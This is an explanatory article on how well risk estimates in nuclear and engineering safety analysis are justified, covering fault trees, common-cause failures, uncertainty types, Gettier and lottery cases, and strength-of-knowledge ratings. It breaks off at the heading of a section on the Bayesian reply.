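# Justified knowledge and overconfident belief in safety risk analysis

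## What a risk estimate says and what it rests on

Safety risk analysis is the study of how a system might cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Nuclear engineers developed many of its methods, space agencies use them, and AI developers have begun to make similar claims about their models. An analysis often ends in a number, such as one chance in 10,000 a year of a serious accident, which somebody then uses to decide whether to run a plant. Even if the analyst feels certain of the number, that certainty does not make the plant safer. To judge whether anyone knows that the risk is low, a reader has to ask what the number means and what supports it.

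### Hazard, risk and risk estimate

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk also includes the likelihood that the hazard will cause actual loss, and safeguards reduce that likelihood. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of crossing the ocean, where the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a large liner, although the hazard is the same. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it.

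People use the word "risk" in many ways. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical meanings and says the standard one among professional risk analysts is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Kaplan and Garrick think this multiplication is misleading because it equates rare catastrophes with frequent small losses. One chance in a million of killing 1,000 people and one chance in 1,000 of killing one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would consider them equivalent. A committee of the Society for Risk Analysis decided that agreeing on one set of definitions was unrealistic. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, give seven general definitions of risk and a separate list of ways to measure it, and warn that none of the measures is the risk itself.

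A risk estimate is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a defined harm will occur in a defined period or number of uses. "The cooling system will fail on 1 demand in 10,000" is a risk estimate, but "The cooling system is very reliable" is not, because it gives no probability. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to work. The unit matters because, at that rate, a system that faces one demand a decade will probably never fail, while one that faces ten a day will fail about once every three years.

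### Building an estimate from parts

Analysts can estimate the risk of common accidents by counting them. Reactor accidents are too rare for that, so nuclear analysts build the estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, which they can observe. In this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst lists accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and adds up the probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick reduce it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be?

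The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the steps in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Analysts first specify the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. (The NRC calls this outcome the "hazard", but Kaplan and Garrick use the word differently.) Then they list initiating events, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each one happens. They use an event tree to trace what could happen next, with a branch wherever a safety system either works or fails. For each path that ends in core damage, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures along the path. They then add the results for all these paths to get the estimate.

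The NRC began to develop these assessments in the 1970s. An early calculation for NASA gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), this result discouraged the agency from further quantitative work until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Two pumps

Analysts draw a fault tree to find the probability that one safety system fails. They put the unwanted event at the top and work down to its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together to produce the event, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

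Take a cooling system with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water by itself. The top event is "no cooling water", and it needs both pumps to fail, so an AND gate joins "pump A fails" to "pump B fails". Suppose that each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Independence here means that news of pump A's failure leaves the chance of pump B's failure at 1 in 100. That is a strong assumption. The same crew may service both pumps, for instance, and may leave the same valve shut on each. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause of this kind, which disables both. The tree now needs an OR gate at the top, because the water can stop in two ways. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. That leaves each pump a probability of 0.009 of failing for reasons of its own,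 and both do so together with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is

0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

The system is nearly eleven times as likely to fail as first calculated, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of that probability. Adding a third pump would bring the probability down to 1 in a million if failures were independent, but only to about 1 in 1,000 if the shared cause disables all three pumps.

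Both calculations use the same failure rate for a single pump. A technician who tested each pump alone for years would find 1 failure in 100 whichever calculation was right, so those tests cannot show which one is. That evidence would have to come from occasions when both pumps had to run, or from a study of what the pumps have in common. This is why NRC analysts give special attention to problems that can disable several components at once.

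The error also carries into the estimated accident frequency. If the pipe breaks once in 100 years and a break causes core damage whenever both pumps fail, the assessment gives one accident in a million years with independent pumps and about one in 92,500 years with the shared cause included.

### Two readings of "probability"

The statement that a pump has a 1 in 100 probability of failure has two common readings. The first treats it as a frequentist probability, which Aven and colleagues define as the fraction of times an event would occur if the situation could recur endlessly. Nobody can run endless trials, so the true value is generally unknown and analysts have to estimate it.

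On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick explain it with a basket that holds 1,000 numbered coupons. A person about to draw one without looking has a definite level of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and they call that level "probability 0.632". Someone who then gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow's race is claiming the same level of confidence that it will win, even though the race will happen only once. Analysts need this reading for rare accidents because a new plant has no past accidents to count.

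A degree of belief depends on what the believer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked him beforehand whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have said of course not. His answer would have been sincere and reasonable given what he knew, even though the snake was there. Kaplan and Garrick still hold, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two people with exactly the same information must assign the same probabilities. Aven and colleagues also describe a less strict definition based on betting, in which a probability is the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. This definition allows two people with the same evidence to name different prices.

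Nuclear analysts combine the two readings by treating a pump's long-run failure frequency as a fixed but unknown quantity and assigning degrees of belief to its possible values. For example, an analyst might be 90 percent confident that the pump fails on no more than 1 demand in 60. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability of frequency".

### Chance and ignorance

The combined format separates aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture, illustrates the difference with a safety relief valve. More data will narrow the epistemic uncertainty about the valve's true failure rate, but will not remove the aleatory uncertainty about how many times the valve will operate before it fails.

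Whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic depends partly on the question. In another of the lecture's examples, a crack in a weld grows at a rate that depends on the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. For a weld picked at random, those conditions vary by chance. For one particular weld, they are facts that somebody could in principle measure, so the uncertainty about them is epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models. Both kinds of uncertainty can also be present together. Wind loads on a building vary by chance, but Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that engineers estimate the pattern of that variation from a limited historical record, so the estimated pattern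 is also uncertain.

The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRA divides epistemic uncertainty into three types, all of which apply to the pumps. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs. For example, each pump may actually fail once in 70 demands. Model uncertainty concerns the structure, such as the decision to treat the failures as independent. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out, such as a flood in the pump room. An analyst may omit floods to keep the work manageable, or may never have thought of them, in which case the flood is an unknown unknown.

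### The same number twice

Consider two invented valves, each with an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. The estimate for valve A comes from a long operating record, with 20 failures in 200,000 demands. Valve B is a new design that nobody has tested, and its estimate is an engineer's guess. Pressed to explain it, she says that she is 99 percent sure the design is sound, in which case it would practically never fail, and that she leaves a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would make it fail once in 100 demands. Her arithmetic is correct:

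(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0001.

The valves are equivalent for a bet on the next demand, but not over 10,000 demands. Valve A will fail about once. Valve B will most likely never fail, but if it has the flaw, it will fail about 100 times. A new failure would also affect the two estimates differently. One more failure of valve A would make 21 in a little over 200,000 demands, which would barely change its estimate. If valve B fails on its first demand, the engineer has to conclude that it has the flaw and raise her estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

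Kaplan and Garrick argue mathematically that a single number is not enough to express a risk. A single probability is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by how strongly the analyst believes in each. Very different spreads of belief can have the same average, so readers cannot recover the spread from it. They therefore ask analysts to report a family of curves.

Some failure records give much more precise failure rates than others. According to industry-wide figures from 2015 in the NRC lecture, emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452 trials, and explosive valves, which a small charge operates, failed 3 times in 713. The estimated rates are similar, at about 1 in 350 and 1 in 240, but the valves' rate is much less certain. A 95 percent interval (a range produced by a method that captures the true value at least 19 times in 20) runs from roughly 1 in 400 to 1 in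 310 for the generators, and from roughly 1 in 1,150 to 1 in 80 for the valves. Even the generators' record is limited, because it pools many plants. According to the lecture, pooling makes analysts surer about the whole population, but not necessarily about the particular plant they are analyzing.

Reporting the spread does not solve the problem, because the engineer's 99 percent was also a guess. Hansson points out that experts have been wrong before, and that for an outsider the chance that they are wrong may be the larger part of the risk. In describing its *Level 3 PRA Project*, the NRC says that modern assessments also ask how confident the analysts are in their answers to the usual three questions. One of the example formats that Aven and colleagues list for describing a risk gives the probability, the background knowledge that supports it, and a judgement of how strong that knowledge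 is. They do not prescribe this format, and say that which format is suitable depends on the situation.

Engineers set out this backing in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For valve A, they would cite the operating record and argue that future demands will resemble past ones. For valve B, they would have to replace the guess with tests or analysis. A reviewer of either case would look for defeaters, claims that would make belief in the valve's safety unjustified if the reviewer accepted them.

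### Two things called "model risk"

The glossary defines a model as a simplified representation of an object. The fault tree for the two pumps is a model, and its first version was wrong by a factor of eleven if the pumps shared a cause of failure. "Model risk" in this sense is the risk that an analyst's model is wrong, and it arises for bridges and reactors as much as for software.

An AI model, by contrast, is a computer program, such as the one behind a chatbot, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. Here "model risk" means the harm that the program might cause or help somebody to cause. Both senses of the term can apply to a single estimate. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on sample requests and estimates that it will give dangerous instructions once in 10,000 requests. People may follow those instructions and hurt someone, which is a risk posed by the AI model. The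 sample may also be very different from what real users ask, in which case the developer's model of the chatbot's use is wrong. Better sampling would correct the estimate without changing how dangerous the chatbot is.

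## Knowledge, justified belief and confidence

The chatbot developer might also be right by luck. If real users' requests happen to resemble the test sample, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is accurate, even though nobody compared the two. It would still seem wrong to say the developer knew the risk. Philosophers have long argued about what is missing in cases like this, and their answers affect what a safety analyst can claim to know.

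### Justified true belief

The usual starting point is the three-part analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in which a person knows a statement if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. "Justified" here means that her evidence adequately supports the belief, even if she has never argued for it. Most people, for example, know that five plus five is ten without ever having defended the claim.

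The truth condition does not require proof. If someone flips a coin and nobody looks at it, it may still be true that it landed heads. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Suppose William feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but he did not know that the coin would land tails.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two cases that seem to be justified true belief without being knowledge. In one, a man has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

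Bertrand Russell had already described a simpler case in his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, which a Cambridge University Press blog post retells. Someone walks past a clock that shows 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but the clock stopped the day before. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), the computer scientist John Rushby describes this pattern as bad luck followed by good luck. The stopped clock could easily have made the belief false, but the person happened to look when it showed the right time.

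### The stuck sensor

The same thing can happen in a plant. Suppose an operator has to keep the pressure in a tank below 80 bar. His panel shows 70 bar. The sensor has been accurate for ten years and a technician tested it last month, so the operator concludes that the tank is safe. But the sensor stuck at 70 bar on Tuesday. The pressure has varied since then and now happens to be 68 bar.

The operator's belief that the pressure is below the limit is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it. If the pressure had been 95 bar, the panel would have shown 70 and he would have believed the same thing. A reviewer of the day's log would find a correct judgement, reached by the accepted procedure, and no accident, so the fault would go unnoticed.

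One proposal is that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that the person would not have believed the statement if it had been false. The operator clearly fails this test. Most epistemologists reject sensitivity as a general requirement because it leads to odd results. It implies that a woman who can see her hands knows that she has hands, but cannot know that she is not the handless victim of a perfect deception, since a victim would also believe that she was not one. It is still useful to ask whether a gauge would have shown a different reading if the pressure had been dangerous.

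Linda Zagzebski has argued that adding conditions will not solve the problem. If a false belief could meet the extra condition, we can describe a justified false belief that does, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. The result is a new Gettier case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

Rushby expects people who work on safety assurance to be less puzzled, and to blame the justification. A reviewer would criticise an assurance case that relied on a clock without considering that the clock might be faulty. The operator's belief has the same weakness, because he relied on one sensor with no second reading to compare it with.

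### Justification from reliable processes

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, as reading a working gauge does and guessing does not. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable. Other philosophers, called internalists, hold that justification depends only on the person's internal states, such as experiences and memories. For them, the operator is as well justified on the day the sensor sticks as on the day before, since everything looks the same to him.

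Frank Ramsey suggested that justification should come from a reliable process. A reliabilist can treat the two days differently, but only by choosing how to describe the process. "Reading control-panel gauges" yields true beliefs nearly every time, while "reading a sensor stuck at 70" yields a true belief only when the pressure happens to be below the limit. Rushby comments that Ramsey's suggestion only moves the difficulty to defining a reliable process.

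Reliabilism does not rule out lucky true beliefs either. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief that he sees a barn is true, but most people hesitate to say he knows it.

Risk analysts face a more practical difficulty, because reliability depends on how often a process gets things right. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but an analyst who estimates the frequency of reactor accidents has very few accidents to compare with the estimates. This makes it hard to show that the analyst's method is reliable, even if it is.

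### The lottery

Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery. The odds alone convince her that it will lose, and it does. Her evidence made this 99.9999 percent probable, yet it seems wrong to say she knew the ticket would lose.

An analyst may be in the same position as a ticket holder who believes their ticket will lose because the chance of winning is so small. If a sound assessment gives a reactor one chance in a million of core damage this year, the analyst's grounds for saying "there will be no core damage this year" also seem to be only that the chance is small. Better safety systems could reduce it to one in a billion, but the analyst would still have the same kind of grounds.

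Philosophers disagree about what the ticket holder lacks. On one view, a belief is justified when it is sufficiently likely to be true, given the evidence. Martin Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, calls this the "risk minimisation" view and attributes it to Russell, Roderick Chisholm, Alvin Goldman and Laurence BonJour, among others. It is appealing because hardly any belief is certain, and if justification does not require certainty, high probability seems the natural alternative. On this view the ticket holder is justified, so her belief is another justified true belief that falls short of knowledge.

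Smith thinks she is not justified at all. He imagines a laptop that sets its background colour at random, to red once in a million times and to blue otherwise. Its owner switches it on and, before the screen lights up, sees that his friend Bruce's laptop has a blue background. The owner can properly say that Bruce's background is blue, but he should say only that his own is overwhelmingly likely to be blue. Yet he misperceives colours more often than once in a million times, so the better-justified belief is the less probable one, which no probability threshold for justification can explain.

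Smith explains the difference by asking what would follow if each belief were false. If Bruce's background is not blue, something must have gone wrong, such as a hallucination or an optical illusion. If the owner's background turns out to be red, nothing has gone wrong, because getting the "red" number needs no more explanation than getting any other. Smith therefore proposes that evidence can justify a belief only if the belief is true in all the most normal situations in which one would have that evidence. He calls this "normic support". If a belief with normic support is false, there must be a special explanation.

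He finds the same distinction in the law. A court may hold a bus company liable because a witness says one of its buses caused an accident, but not merely because the company runs 95 percent of the buses in the area, even if witnesses are wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

Failure rates seem to be the same kind of evidence as the 95 percent. If a type of valve fails once in 10,000 demands, the rate already allows for a failure on the next demand. Engineers would look for a physical cause, such as a worn seal, but they would not have to explain why their evidence had misled them. If that is right, no failure rate, however low, justifies believing that the valve will work next time. An engineer who has just seen the valve shut and the flow stop has better justification for believing that it is shut, because if the flow were in fact continuing, what the engineer saw would need an explanation.

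The two views also treat long lists of components differently. Suppose that a plant has 200 independent components, each with a 99.5 percent probability of surviving the year, and that 99 percent is enough for justification. On the risk minimisation view, an analyst is justified in believing of each component that it will survive. The probability that all of them survive is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so she is not justified in believing that they all will. Normic support does not fade in this way. If the evidence supports each of several statements, it supports all of them together. That sounds tidier, but it could be dangerous in a safety review. If each of 200 inspection reports has a 0.5 percent chance of error, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is wrong, and normic support alone would not warn the reviewer.

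Smith is cautious about his own proposal and admits that the preference for witnesses over statistics may be a prejudice. Even if it is, the lottery remains a problem for anyone who claims to know that an accident will not happen. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) argues that if we knew that no explosion would take place in a factory, we would have no reason to talk about a risk of explosion. An analyst who reports a risk of one in a million therefore admits to not knowing whether the accident will happen.

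### Three claims an analyst might make

Consider a gas pressure regulator of a kind common in houses. An analyst has records that cover 500,000 regulator-years and contain 20 failures, a rate of 1 in 25,000 a year. About the regulator in one particular house, she might claim any of the following:

- **Outcome:** it will not fail this year.
- **Probability:** the probability that it will fail this year is below 1 in 10,000.
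- **Support:** the evidence supports that estimate.

She can know the outcome only if the regulator survives the year and her grounds are good enough. If the lottery verdict is right, a failure rate is never good enough, and she would need grounds of another kind. For example, she would know that the regulator will not fail in service this year if the owner had removed it and capped the pipe.

The requirements for knowing the probability depend on what she means by it. If she means a long-run frequency, there is a true rate for regulators like this one in similar conditions. She knows her claim only if that rate is below 1 in 10,000 and she has records that are relevant to this house. This year's outcome will hardly settle whether the rate is that low, since a regulator with a failure probability of 1 in 2,000 will most likely survive the year, and one with a probability of 1 in 25,000 could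 still fail.

If an analyst states a probability as her degree of belief, there is no true rate for it to match. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, hold that such a probability has no "correct" value. The analyst can sincerely hold her belief on poor evidence, so a reader has to ask what evidence supports it.

To know that the evidence supports her estimate, she needs accurate records, a correct calculation, and adequate reason to think that this house resembles the ones in the records. She can check much of this without waiting for the year to end. If she copied the wrong column from a table, the evidence does not support her estimate, however sure she is of it.

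Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the house stands by the sea, where salt air corrodes the regulator's spring, and the true failure rate there is 1 in 2,000. The outcome claim will probably still turn out to be true, but the probability claim, read as a frequency, is false. If nobody had ever reported corrosion and she had no other reason to suspect it, her evidence supported the estimate but was misleading. But if she left out reports of corrosion that were in her own files, her evidence as a whole did not support the estimate.

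Hansson's warning that experts can be wrong concerns the support claim. If experts put the probability that a new micro-organism will mutate and become virulent at 1 in 100,000,000, the report's readers may care more about how certain that conclusion is than about whether the risk is acceptable. He therefore wants analysts to separate probabilities based on observed frequencies from those based on experts' estimates.

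### Aven's definition of risk knowledge

In the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, Aven and colleagues define knowledge that something is the case as "justified beliefs", without requiring those beliefs to be true. In *The Epistemology of Risk*, Lindaas and Bakken (2025) connect this definition with the earlier work of Terje Aven, the risk scientist who led the glossary committee, and quote his reasons from his 2014 book.

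Aven starts from the claim that analysts may understand a system well and have strong arguments that it will not fail over the next year, but neither they nor anyone else can know this for sure. The analysts can express their beliefs as a probability. Since beliefs belong to people, he concludes that knowledge is subjective, or at best shared among people such as experts. His account then depends mostly on what "justified" means. He takes a justified belief to be the result of a reliable process, one that generally produces true beliefs.

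Lindaas and Bakken have some sympathy with this because risks concern events that have not happened, so nobody can compare beliefs about them with the facts. They also agree with Aven that a risk is always a risk to someone. For example, a planned terrorist attack is a risk to the possible victims but not to the planners.

Aven is right that nobody can confirm the outcome in advance, but the definition can still include truth, because a belief can be true without being confirmed. A belief about how the unseen coin landed is one example. Leaving truth out also allows false beliefs to count as knowledge. Suppose that the tank is at 95 bar, the sensor is still stuck at 70, and the operator has done everything he was trained to do. If that justifies his belief that the pressure is below 80 bar, then he knows it is below 80 bar by the glossary's definition.

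When the home team wins in the final seconds, spectators may still say they "knew" it would lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most epistemologists regard this as exaggeration. A better objection to the view that only truths can be known is that engineers seem to know Newtonian physics, which is false as a complete account of motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person can know the theory, much as one can know Isaac Newton, without knowing that it is true. An engineer can also know that the theory predicts the load on a bridge closely enough, which is true.

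### The circularity objection

Lindaas and Bakken have a different worry, which is that the definition cannot explain why justification matters. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Justification is valuable as a means to something else, and not for its own sake.
2. In the search for knowledge, the thing it leads to is truth.
3. If knowledge is justified belief and nothing more, a defender of the definition cannot appeal to truth.
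4. The defender still has to explain why anyone should prefer the best-justified belief.
5. The only explanation left is that it is the best justified, which assumes the value that needed explaining.

They adopt BonJour's idea that justification has only instrumental value. They argue that without some way out of the circle, justification loses its value and knowledge becomes mere belief.

A defender could deny that there is a circle, since Aven explains what makes a belief the best justified, namely that the most reliable process produced it. Lindaas and Bakken answer that reliability is just one account of justification among many, so this reply only repeats the original claim. That answer seems too hasty, because "choose the belief from the most reliable process" does say more than "choose the best-justified belief". But Aven defines a reliable process as one that generally produces true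 beliefs, so the explanation again depends on truth.

Another reply is to accept that the argument is circular but claim that this is harmless. Some philosophers defend induction (reasoning from past cases to new ones) this way. An argument that assumes its conclusion as a premise is worthless, but they think an argument may be sound if it only uses the rule it supports, such as arguing that induction will work because it has worked before. Lindaas and Bakken do not think this defence helps here, because nobody would adopt the rule of selecting the best-justified belief without already accepting that such beliefs are preferable.

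In the reply they find most promising, the definition means only that knowledge does not require truth, and it leaves open whether knowledge involves more than justified belief. Justification could then serve some other goal. They consider two candidates, the capacity to solve problems and empirical adequacy, which means roughly agreement with what people observe. The capacity to solve problems looks more like skill than knowledge of facts, and empirical adequacy is a lesser goal than truth. Either goal would remove the circle, but it would also add a third element to an account that was distinctive for having only two.

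Lindaas and Bakken also point out that Aven's choice of reliabilism is awkward. Its supporters developed it to strengthen the tie between knowledge and truth by basing beliefs on processes that respond to the world, but Aven uses it in an account that drops the truth condition. Lindaas and Bakken say that somebody has to explain how this combination works, though they do not say it is impossible.

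Rushby's position suggests that truth can be the aim of justification even if some justified beliefs are false. Like Aven, he gives up truth as a test, because only the omniscient could apply it, and settles for well-justified belief. His standard is indefeasibility, which requires that nobody can imagine new information that would overturn the belief. But he wants well-justified belief because it is the best available approach to truth. Aven could take the same view, and his definition of a reliable process already comes close to it. That would remove the circularity, although a false belief could still count as knowledge. The analyst can avoid that result too, by keeping the truth condition and claiming to know only what her evidence supports.

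### Confidence

On all of these accounts, a confident belief can be true without being knowledge. William was confident and right about the coin, but he had no grounds for his belief. The operator with the stuck sensor could be completely certain after ten years of accurate readings and still be right only by luck.

Whether knowledge requires belief is more controversial. In an example from the philosopher Colin Radford, Albert takes a quiz on English history. He thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but that answer and many of his others are correct. Radford concludes that Albert learned the dates, never forgot them, and knows them without believing them. Some philosophers reply that he believes them tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know them. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel found evidence that many ordinary speakers react as Radford did.

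Suppose that a maintenance worker, asked which valves will stick in cold weather, keeps naming the right ones and says each time that she is guessing. Her employer would be foolish to ignore her because she hesitates. Her record is better evidence than her tone of voice, and the same goes for a confident colleague who is often wrong. (Whether people's stated probabilities match how often events occur is the question of calibration.)

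An analyst can also know a risk while remaining unsure of the outcome. If she has good evidence that a pump fails on 1 demand in 100, she should be 99 percent confident that it will work next time. Greater confidence would be a mistake, even if the pump then worked.

It is less clear whether the stakes affect what someone knows. In an example from the philosopher Jason Stanley, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on it, she can say that she knows it will be open this Saturday. If she has a bill to pay and almost no money in her account, the same memory no longer seems enough for her to know this. Stanley concludes that it is harder to know something when more depends on it. One could reply that Hannah knows just as much in both cases but ought to check when the stakes are high. On either view, an engineer may accept a supplier's word about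 a garden pump but need test results for a pump that cools a reactor.

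## How strong the support for a probability is

An engineer can arrive at the same failure probability for a pump from a supplier's word or from a long series of tests, and someone who reads only the number cannot tell which she used. Some risk scientists want her to describe her evidence alongside the probability, while others think a properly chosen probability already accounts for all her doubts.

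### Probability given background knowledge

P(A) is the usual notation for the probability of an event A. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues write P(A|K), the probability of A given the analyst's background knowledge K, to show that the probability depends on that knowledge. K includes the analyst's data, models and assumptions. Aven counts justified beliefs as knowledge, so parts of K can be false. The tested and untested valves in the earlier example had the same P but very different K.

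K also includes unwritten assumptions, such as a belief about how the system works. According to *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, the probability depends on these too. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven (2019) gives the example of a probability below 1 in 10 million that holds only under an assumption. That figure offers little reassurance if the assumption is probably false. Aven would call a food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge supporting that probability is strong enough.

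Flage and colleagues want analysts to report the strength of K because the person who assesses a risk is usually not the one who decides what to do about it. Politicians who choose safety measures from an expert's report don't know how much the expert trusts the figures unless the expert tells them. If they see only a very low probability, they may dismiss a severe event about which the expert knew almost nothing. *Out of sight but still in mind* also warns against this mistake.

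In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven give the example of an analyst who needs the probability that gas leaking on an offshore oil platform will ignite, but who has only a crude model of how the gas spreads. They think she should report, beside the probability, that she has little confidence in her gas model. They do not want her to call the probability itself uncertain, because it already expresses her uncertainty.

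### Rating one estimate

Flage and colleagues judge strength of knowledge by four criteria: how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data there is, how much experts agree, and how well they understand the phenomena. Knowledge is strong only if it does well on all four. It is weak if it does badly on any of them, for instance because the assumptions are strong simplifications or the models predict poorly. Anything in between is medium.

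Take an invented warehouse that stores batteries in separate bays. An analyst estimates that a fire will start once in 100 years and that 1 fire in 200 will spread beyond its bay. Her estimate of the probability of a spreading fire in a given year is

0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The owner will accept up to 1 in 10,000. The figure of 1 in 200 comes from test fires that engineers lit behind a shut fire door, and she has assumed that the door will be shut in the warehouse too. She could rate her knowledge as follows:

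- **Assumptions:** weak. On busy days the workers prop the door open.
- **Data:** medium. The rate at which fires start comes from a long industry record, but the rate at which they spread comes from a single spreading fire in 200 tests.
- **Agreement:** strong. Fire engineers from three firms accept both figures for a bay with its door shut.
- **Understanding:** strong. Engineers know how these batteries burn behind a shut door, and their models predicted the test fires accurately.

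Her knowledge is weak overall because of the door. If the owner fits a door that nobody can prop open, her knowledge rises to medium, but the estimate is still 1 in 20,000.

Other versions of the method are more lenient. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, score each criterion from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) and take a weighted average. They add a fifth criterion, the experts' competence, from Khorsandi and Aven (2017), in *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments*. If the warehouse engineers score 3 for competence and all the weights are equal, the average is

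(1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.4,

which is better than moderate. But the engineers' agreement concerns fires behind a shut door, so it cannot make up for a door that is open. The stricter rule seems right here. Its drawback is that almost any new technology will do badly on at least one criterion, so a reader who sees "weak" on every report will learn little from it.

A weak rating matters more if the conclusion is sensitive to the doubtful point. Flage and Aven call the sensitivity significant if a relatively small change would alter the conclusion, and minor if only an unrealistically large one would. The warehouse's risk would reach the owner's limit if 1 fire in 100 spread instead of 1 in 200.

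### Assumption-deviation risk

A sensitivity analysis shows what would happen if an assumption were wrong. In 2013 Aven proposed that analysts also judge how likely the assumption is to be wrong, by how much, and how strong the knowledge behind those judgements is. He called this the assumption-deviation risk. Flage and colleagues illustrate it with a plant where the analyst has assumed that leaking gas ignites at once. She would compare the expected number of deaths if ignition is immediate, E[X|T=0], with the expected number if it takes 30 seconds, E[X|T=30], and consider how likely such a delay is.

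The warehouse analyst can do the same for the door. Suppose she judges that it is open 5 percent of the time, that fires are no more likely to start then, and that 1 fire in 10 will spread if it is open. The proportion of fires that spread is now

(0.95 × 0.005) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.00975.

With a fire starting once in 100 years, the probability of a spreading fire rises to about 1 in 10,300 a year, which is barely within the limit. If the door is open 10 percent of the time, the probability is about 1 in 6,900, which is over the limit. The decision depends on how often the door is open, which the analyst can find out by watching it.

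This calculation includes the door in the probability instead of leaving it in the background knowledge. But the new estimate depends on new judgements, such as the 1 in 10, which people may also question. Flage and colleagues accept that the probability will always leave out some of K, including the data and the current understanding of the phenomena.

The purpose of the assessment also affects which deviations matter. When an analyst compares a risk with a limit, Bani-Mustafa and colleagues look only for deviations that would make the real risk higher than the estimate. When she compares two designs, cautious assumptions can also mislead her, since one design may look more dangerous only because its analyst was more cautious. Their method covers assumptions that change a number in the model but leaves out assumptions about the model's structure, which is a large gap. It would not cover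 the choice to treat two pumps as independent, which made the estimate in the earlier example wrong by a factor of eleven.

### Pedigree scores

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a more detailed notation, called NUSAP, for the numbers that scientists give to policymakers. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the probability that a warehouse fire will spread, the numeral is 0.005 and the unit is spreading fires per fire. The analyst might give the NUSAP spread as "a factor of five". The assessment might be "optimistic", because the tests left out open doors.

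The pedigree describes how people produced the number. Experts score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria, which vary with the kind of information. The Dutch environmental agency PBL prints a scoring table for data on emissions, whose four criteria also suit the test fires:

| Criterion | What the analyst finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy representation (how close the measured thing is to the thing of interest) | Tests behind a shut door resemble real fires but are not the same | 2 |
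| Empirical basis | Direct measurements on a small sample | 3 |
| Methodological rigour | A reliable method, common in an established field | 3 |
| Validation | Nobody has compared the tests with real warehouse fires | 0 |

The total is 8 out of a possible 16, which gives a strength of 0.5. PBL suggests plotting each input's strength against its contribution to the spread of the final result. Further research would help most on inputs with low strength and a large contribution.

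The score of 0.5 does not mean that the number has a 50% chance of being right, and two experts may score the same tests differently. PBL therefore recommends diagrams that show the lowest and highest scores in a group, because an average would hide the disagreement. PBL also warns that people tend to give high scores to numbers from their own institutes, and that a low score does not mean bad research. A careful scientist in a young field may have only an educated guess.

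### The Bayesian reply

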